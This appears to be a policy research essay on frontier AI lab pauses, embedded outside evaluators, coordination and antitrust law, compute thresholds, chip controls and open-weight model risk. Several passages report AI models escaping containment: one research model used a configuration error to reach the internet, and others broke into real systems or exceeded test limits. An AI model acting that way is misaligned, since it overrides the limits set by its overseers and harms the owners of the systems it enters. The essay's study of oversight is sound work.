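| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Its models had broken into real systems during tests |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments |
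| How long | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 11 days, until 1 October | Several weeks |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and safety tests in August and restarted the largest run on 28 August. The September figures come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August.

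The information about all three pauses comes from the labs themselves. METR and Redwood had some access to OpenAI's systems in 2026, but they were looking for flaws, not checking that training had stopped. OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that it had ended its second pause three weeks earlier.

The pauses show that a lab will stop dangerous work when its containment has visibly failed and its engineers can repair it. They are weak evidence that a lab would stop for months over a danger it couldn't fix. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during either pause, the 25 days would have set it back about one point on Epoch AI's index, at the usual rate of 14 points a year. A difference that small can't be measured reliably.

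### Letting outsiders in

Outside testers had already proved useful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in 2025, an American government team with early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, found two new security flaws in it. But the lab decided how much testers could see. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

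On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then negotiated hard over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms OpenAI agreed with four organisations on 16 November.

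| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legal material and model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study is not yet settled | Details not settled in public |
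| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests, with eight more weeks planned for 2027 | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of how models work inside during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |

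Anthropic has largely kept its promise for one evaluator. OpenAI has started a useful pilot, but it falls well short of what Altman promised. None of OpenAI's four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

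Mowshowitz notes a more serious gap, which is that none of OpenAI's evaluators has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. If OpenAI announced another pause, outsiders would still have to take its word for most of it.

More access would not solve every problem. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site. The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed details or were overconfident. Researchers also told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that a model's behaviour in tests often doesn't predict what it will do elsewhere. Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the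 intended limits in tests by two outside partners.

Evaluators' financial ties to the labs are another difficulty. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The nonprofit evaluators are more independent, but they are small and could perhaps cover two leading labs properly, but not eight. Embedded evaluation therefore depends on development staying concentrated in a few labs.

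### What a shareholder gets

Some people who worry about AI might invest in a leading lab, either to earn money for safety work or to influence the company. Anthropic's value rose about 240-fold, from about $4 billion when it made its promise to pause to $965 billion in May 2026. Early investors gained less than that because the company kept issuing new shares, and someone buying now can't expect similar returns.

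Influence over a lab is hard to buy. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that Microsoft, after investing billions in OpenAI, still had no direct say in its governance in April 2024, only a non-voting board observer. An ordinary investor in a lab worth nearly a trillion dollars would have negligible influence. OpenAI's employees had far more. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of them signed a letter demanding his return, and he came back.

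State officials also achieved more than shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before OpenAI changed its corporate structure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. Investing in a lab is thus mainly a way to make money, and it gives the investor a financial reason to oppose a slowdown.

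### The case against going inside

Someone who joins a lab out of concern for safety may still speed up the race. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI in 2026 for Anthropic, which had a reputation for safety that drew him there, but he continued to work on pre-training. He switched to safety research only a week before he resigned on 8 September, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Even safety research can help a lab sell its product, because customers also want a model that behaves predictably.

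*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs at these labs without preparing applicants for what they are joining. A commenter responds by asking whether the labs would be better with no safety staff, or with staff who worry less. That is a good argument for taking a safety job, since the replacement might care less, but it doesn't justify a job in pre-training, where the best a worried employee can hope for is to move later.

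Staff may also come to think or talk like their employer. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. A former OpenAI employee, commenting on Shlegeris's essay, admitted that many policies pushed by safety people, including some of his own, had been mostly for show. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for solving the problem, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also said openly that the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years was over 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, though he stayed in his job.

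Employees who dissent can lose equity or their jobs. Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise it, though Altman said that in May of that year the company removed the clauses that silenced departing employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR.

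OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three have disclosed. Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither side has published the evidence. Either way, the dismissals may discourage others from speaking up. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Employees with that fear are unlikely to approach an evaluator who would then have to tell OpenAI.

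Leaving can be more effective than staying. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised embedded evaluators. The break-ins had already put both companies under pressure, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Coxon. But people took his warning seriously because he was an insider, and he could give it only once. As Sharma and Monalisa argue, the public shouldn't have to rely on employees speaking out to learn of a danger.

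Every form of access described here also depends on the lab's consent. Public pressure can improve the terms, as it may have done at Anthropic, whose negotiators became more open as the talks went on. Only binding law could stop a lab from withdrawing its consent.

### When a place inside is worth more

A safety job inside a lab does the most good if the lab is likely to matter and has few safety staff. If the value of a safety team grows logarithmically with its size, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, an eleventh person would add about 19 times as much as a 201st. This fits Shlegeris's view that another person who can put safeguards into practice adds much less at Anthropic, where many others would do the same work. By this calculation, the smaller team is the better choice unless its lab is less than about a nineteenth as likely as the other to build the decisive system. But the calculation assumes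 that managers at both labs are equally willing to listen, and a lab may have few safety staff because its managers don't want them.

The job matters as much as the company. An employee who can change how the lab monitors its models, secures its weights or decides on a release has opportunities that no outsider has, as long as the lab stays among the leaders and governments don't take over the decisions. Someone whose daily work makes models more capable needs a definite plan for moving to a different role, and a date for leaving if that doesn't happen.

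An outside post is better for work that many labs can use, and for anyone who needs to publish without permission. METR's six people at Anthropic have some of the advantages of both inside and outside posts, but very few such positions exist. Someone who can't afford to lose the salary and shares has reason to hesitate before joining a lab, since the lab could count on their silence when a warning was most needed.

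## What can governments and rival labs do when the developers are few?

In an agreement without a referee, the labs in each pair have to trust or check each other. Since *n* labs form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, five labs form 10 and fifty form 1,225. A shared inspector removes most of this burden because each lab deals only with the inspector, but the inspector's work still grows with the number of labs. If every lab needed a resident team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, five labs would need 30 inspectors and fifty would need 300.

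The places to inspect are also few and hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. He expected that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

### When an agreement holds

Suppose *n* equal rival labs agree to slow down and share a market worth 1 in each period, so each gets 1/*n*. A lab that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one period, but the others then go back to racing and it gets nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight a lab gives to the next period compared with this one, so the period after next counts for δ², and so on.

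Keeping the agreement is worth (1/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1/(*n*(1 − δ)). Breaking it is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds if 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Labs in the agreement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest weight on the next period | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Real labs have unequal market shares. By the same reasoning, a lab with a share *s* of the market must weight the next period by at least 1 − *s* to keep cooperating. That minimum is 0.50 for a lab with half the market and 0.95 for a lab with 5%. The smallest members have the most to gain from cheating, if they are strong enough to take the market.

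Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the other labs need *k* periods to notice, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. For three labs and monthly periods, the required weight rises from 0.67 if detection takes one month to 0.93 if it takes six. Evaluators inside the labs could help an agreement survive simply by shortening that delay.

The bigger problem is that the defector may never face punishment. A company that cheats on an ordinary cartel has to compete with the same rivals next year, but a lab that wins the race to transformative AI might not. Let *q* be the chance that a defector wins the whole market permanently. The condition then becomes δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Since δ is below 1, the threat of punishment can't sustain the agreement once *q* reaches 1/*n*, however patient the labs are. That threshold is one in three for three labs and one in ten for ten labs.

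Automated AI research would raise *q*, because a few months of secret work could then produce a lead of years. An agreement is easier to keep if the labs make it and start checking compliance before AI research is automated.

The model is too pessimistic in treating winning as pure gain. A lab that expects a race to end in an AI takeover has a reason to hold back even if nobody can punish it for racing. Several chief executives say they see the danger this way, but their companies' investors may not, and in the model an agreement can fail even if some labs are cautious.

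### From a staff letter to deadlines

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), the statement acknowledged that labs face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Labs would host embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose a halt, but argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

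Altman agreed the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details still needed work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each company can still slow only itself. As a smaller start, the paper suggests that each lab publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. A lab could do that without waiting for its competitors, although the figures alone wouldn't slow anybody down.

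Companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September have since agreed to dates for some safety measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. These commitments are better than a general promise because outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor by a given date, but they don't limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

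The leading labs are also planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create it and hope to launch it by early 2027. Its jobs would include defining how labs report incidents. Altman told employees that the labs would have to set it up without the government.

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published competing plans within hours of each other. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards for how far AI may surpass people. The table draws on Diario TI's comparison of the two, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

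| | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress | The labs, by agreement |
| What would slow development | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor, and safety thresholds | A ceiling on capability that rises as safeguards and people's own abilities improve |
| Who would check | Public agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block training or release | Not specified |
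| Penalty for breaking the limit | The regulator could block the model | Not specified |

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. As the repeated game suggests, labs have little reason to believe that their rivals are complying with an agreement that has a doubtful measure and no inspector. OpenAI complains that a lab that slows down on its own initiative can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

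Anthropic is trying a milder version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, since a lab can keep working with its previous model while it waits.

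Anthropic has also put off the pre-training of its next model from November to January. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. A competitor deciding whether to match the delay would therefore be unable to verify it.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under a ban, nobody would have to decide how long each wait should be, but lawmakers would still have to define the forbidden level of capability and find out whether anyone was approaching it.

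### The rivals outside the agreement

An agreement between the two leaders to slow down would help only until others caught up. On the September 2026 scores, the next six developers trailed Anthropic and OpenAI by 5 to 7 points. If the two leaders halved their pace to 7 points a year and the rest continued at 14, the followers would close the gap in about nine months to a year. They might take longer, because they would have less to copy. Three of the six are Chinese, so extending the agreement to every American lab would not prevent others from catching up in the same period.

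During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an AI system that has escaped, or stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow AI development. Amodei has only modest hopes for a deeper agreement and wants to keep restricting chip exports to China in the meantime.

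Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 as evidence that bitter rivals can check each other. That agreement had only two parties, which helped, and missiles are easier to count than training runs. Arrangements for checking AI are still limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report's leaders, who include researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, call for joint work on verification, so experts have at least some common ground.

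### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American competition law makes Amodei's second step risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

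European law is even more explicit, since it specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development." In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between labs would have a far better purpose, and European law allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But an American exemption wouldn't protect a company in Europe.

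Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to give paying subscribers a slower-improving product. Their evidence includes the public replies to Amodei's essay and the July staff letter. They have to show an actual agreement, because companies don't break the Sherman Act by separately reaching the same decision. Even a weak case could make executives reluctant to discuss safety in public, because their statements may be cited in a complaint.

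In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson answered that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

Other officials think antitrust law already gives the labs enough room to collaborate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, offered to meet with any lab that has a concern. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes allow more coordination than the debate suggests.

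They are right about much safety work, but the answer depends on what the labs want to do together.

| Joint action | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Sharing details of attacks and weaknesses | Low risk; a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity offers a model |
| Writing common safety tests | Usually acceptable if the tests are narrow and don't shut out rivals |
| Research through a joint venture | Partial protection under a law on cooperative research |
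| Lobbying for a law that slows everyone | Generally protected |
| Agreeing to delay training or releases | High risk without government action |

The cooperative research law gives joint ventures a more lenient legal test and, if they register, spares them triple damages. It suits joint research better than agreements to do less research. The 2014 statement, as Mondaq notes, doesn't settle how the law treats coordination on the pace of development or release timing. That question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

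A statute could avoid most of the difficulty. If Congress made every frontier lab wait 60 days, the labs would be obeying the law and would not need to promise one another anything. The statute would also bind a lab that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. Amodei's move from industry coordination in September to legislation in November therefore makes legal as well as strategic sense.

### Laws written for a few companies

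California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on a few developers, and the EU's AI Act has special rules for the largest general-purpose models. Illinois legislators have considered a similar approach in SB 315.

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million too | A public safety framework, reports on new models, notice of critical incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | From 1 January 2026 |
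| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same group, after amendments | A public safety framework, notice of incidents within 72 hours, registration with a new state office | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | For the largest models, testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and good security | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |

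The three laws differ far more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Only the EU law gives a regulator enough power to force a leading lab to change its plans.

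The American laws depend mainly on disclosure. They can reveal a broken promise or a dangerous incident, and a 72-hour reporting deadline might have revealed some of the break-ins of 2026 sooner. But neither law lets a state stop a training run. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that written reports constrain companies much, since a company can choose to comply only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

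Amodei's proposed federal law would act earlier, requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). This would cover models that outsiders can't see, which matter most if AI research becomes automated. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

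The compute thresholds in all these laws will become outdated. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, barely above the EU's threshold and far below California's. At a sixfold rate, it would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, below both. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they continue to affect only a few frontier systems. Raising them keeps the cost of the rules low but exempts followers that reproduce a dangerous capability with less compute. Regulators who want to cover these followers as well as the frontier need a second test based on what a model can do.

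California's revenue test leaves another gap. One of the well-funded new research labs without a product yet could train a frontier model and still escape the heaviest duties because it has little revenue. This gap hardly matters while today's leaders stay ahead, but it would become serious if a newcomer with a better method overtook them.

### Do the rules protect the incumbents?

Ferguson's remark about moats raises a fair objection, because large companies can often absorb the cost of a rule that would cripple a small competitor. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

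The objection is weak against disclosure laws with high thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, it would consume 4% of the revenue of a company just above California's $500 million line but only 0.03% of Anthropic's at its July run rate. But a company that wants to lead must also match a rival spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and $20 million is about 0.05% of a year's spending at that rate. The price of compute is what keeps newcomers out, and compliance adds almost nothing to it. Start-ups below the threshold would have no compliance costs under these laws.

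A compulsory wait could help challengers if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because the leader would have to wait while its followers continued. A 90-day wait might use up much of a four-month lead. But narrowing the gap between the top two could also make them more tempted to cut corners, unless the rule also covered the runner-up.

The objection is much stronger against private rules. Three leading labs are designing the proposed standards authority, and they could choose tests that suit their own methods or require expensive procedures that only they already have. An exemption for labs that agree on a pace would be riskier, because they could slow down together, spend less on competing and keep their positions. A public regulator that sets the limits, publishes its reasons and hears from smaller companies would reduce this danger but not remove it, since the regulator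 would still rely on the leading labs for much of its technical knowledge.

Governments could also separate the two requests. Congress could set a speed limit by law without letting the companies negotiate one privately, and the Justice Department could approve a narrow exchange of safety information without approving a joint slowdown.

### Chips as a point of control

Governments can count chips even when they can't easily inspect algorithms. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on leading chips. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

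Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. A developer that refused to report its training runs couldn't assemble enough chips for the next one. Governments would first require notice of large training runs, large data centres and large computing jobs that foreign customers run in American-owned clouds. They could later demand a risk assessment before training, and could audit how the chips were used.

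Concentrated ownership of compute makes limits on AI labs easier to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from a few companies, so a regulator could enforce a limit on either lab through those companies, even if the lab didn't cooperate.

One proposed check doesn't require access to a company's secrets. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run fails to answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

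Physical audits can also take little work. Suppose a buyer has secretly moved 5% of its chips elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips chosen at random from the official register, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. To detect a loss of 1% with the same confidence, they need to see about 300. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the buyer owns 100,000 chips or a million. But the register must be complete, and inspectors must be able to enter the building and recognise each chip. Belfield therefore proposes unique identities for chips and a record of every owner.

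He would build two international institutions on this foundation. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check national regulators and share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give governments a reason to accept the agency, because their countries could import the best chips only if the agency had certified their rules.

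American policy is now mostly to withhold chips from China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three export-control bills, among them the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. Strict controls preserve the American lead, but if China expects never to get the chips, it gains nothing by admitting inspectors. Offering some access in return for inspections might achieve more, though it would also strengthen China if it later abandoned the deal. The offer becomes less valuable to China as its own chips improve.

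Chip controls have other limits. A safeguard built into new chips doesn't affect chips already in use, including those smuggled into China. Belfield concedes that his whole approach becomes less useful if algorithms improve a lot or if developers learn to train across many small sites. It works best against developers who need the most compute, usually the frontier labs, and worst against followers reproducing older capabilities.

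### Merging the projects

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together, at shared sites with strict security. The partners would agree on a pilot project and invest more if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to chips would again be the main incentive to join.

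A full merger of the Western labs into a single project might or might not be safer overall, but the partners would no longer need to agree on pace, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. The merger would still need new legislation, because the companies would stop competing with each other.

Buying the companies out would be very expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling only part of itself when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. A partnership could leave the owners in place and share only the largest training runs, but its members would still compete to turn the resulting models into products. They would need rules on who may use a new model, how soon, and whether they may use it to train a better one.

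Belfield thinks institutions like these may take years or decades to build. If AI automates its own research within two or three years, such a partnership could probably achieve no more than a pilot in time. A government in a hurry might take over an existing lab instead, but it would be doing so before it had allies, safeguards or inspectors in place.

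## How would the strategy change if development were not concentrated?

If fifty organisations could build transformative AI, no team of inspectors could monitor them all, and a promise from the two leading developers would have very little effect. Planners would need defences that work no matter who builds the technology. They would also need different plans if a Chinese company or a start-up took the lead, if a government ran the work, or if AI changed the world over decades instead of years.

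### Many developers, or open-weight models near the frontier

If development were not concentrated, it would no longer be true that only a few labs have the most capable AI and that everyone else lags behind them. Fifty equal labs are unlikely any time soon because the cost of being first is rising. More plausibly, a few labs would still train the best models, but one or two of them would publish the weights, giving everyone else nearly the same AI.

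Jobs at any particular lab would lose much of their value. A safety team could still prevent an accident at its own company, but persuading managers to withhold a dangerous model would achieve little if someone else had already published an equally capable one. Voluntary slowdowns would be very hard to sustain, since each additional participant makes cheating more tempting. Safety methods that any developer can use would become more valuable, although users can remove the safeguards from a published model.

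In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to work on adaptation as well, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Successful adaptation makes a society resilient, meaning able to withstand harmful uses of AI that it can't prevent.

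Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why permanent restrictions are so difficult. She distinguishes rules that follow the frontier from rules that try to contain a fixed capability. A duty to report the largest training runs follows the frontier and stays practical because few organisations can afford such runs. Containing a fixed capability, such as AI that could help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because the capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

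The price of using AI is falling very fast. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that a fixed level of performance has become 47% cheaper every quarter for three years, or about 13 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 million of AI today would cost $77,000 in a year, $5,900 in two years and about $455 in three. (This is an average, and the price of any particular skill may fall more slowly.)

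Toner therefore recommends making the most of the *adaptation buffer*, the interval between a frontier capability and its general availability. In practice the buffer can begin earlier, as soon as people can clearly foresee the capability. Suppose testers see a dangerous skill coming six months before a frontier lab achieves it, an open-weight model matches the lab four months later, and its developer withholds the weights for two more weeks. Defenders then have ten and a half months. If the open-weight model is the first to have the skill, defenders have only the early warning and the two-week delay.

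Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced such a delay in August 2026, saying it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

### What can be ready in four months?

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. In hacking, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On tests of particular skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older. The lag was nearly seven months in simulated attacks on whole networks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations, and the networks had no active defenders.

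The buffer for a much more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, was hardly longer. Anthropic announced the model in April, and Z.ai's two-week delay put the release of GLM-5.3's weights at about the end of August. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, defenders had between four and five months. This is only one benchmark, and Anthropic, which ran it, competes with Z.ai.

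Anthropic had used the time to give about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

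Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these maintainers, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* lists the current limits as checking the flaws, the maintainers' capacity and getting users to install the fixes. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds it strange that almost nothing had been fixed and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but withholding them means outsiders can't check most of its figures until later.

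The usual timetable for publishing flaws leaves little slack in a four-month buffer. Finders generally wait 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to fix on average. If someone finds a flaw on the first day of the buffer and it takes the average time to fix, the details become public around day 59, after users have had 45 days to update. But if someone finds a flaw on day 40 and nobody fixes it, its details can stay secret until day 130, about ten days after attackers have gained a model that could find it.

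The table applies a four-month buffer to several defences. The biological examples come from Toner, who says she isn't an expert on them, and their ratings are rough judgements. AISI's tests covered only hacking, so the buffer for biology may be longer or shorter.

| Defence | Ready in four months? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws in a company's own software | Mostly | Business customers used a Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks |
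| Multi-factor authentication, safer default settings, better logs | Mostly | The tools exist, but someone has to install them |
| Fixing volunteer-run software | Partly | Maintainers are already overloaded |
| Securing hospitals, schools and power grids | No | Many lack security staff |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Partly | Willing suppliers can start soon, but a law covering all of them takes longer |
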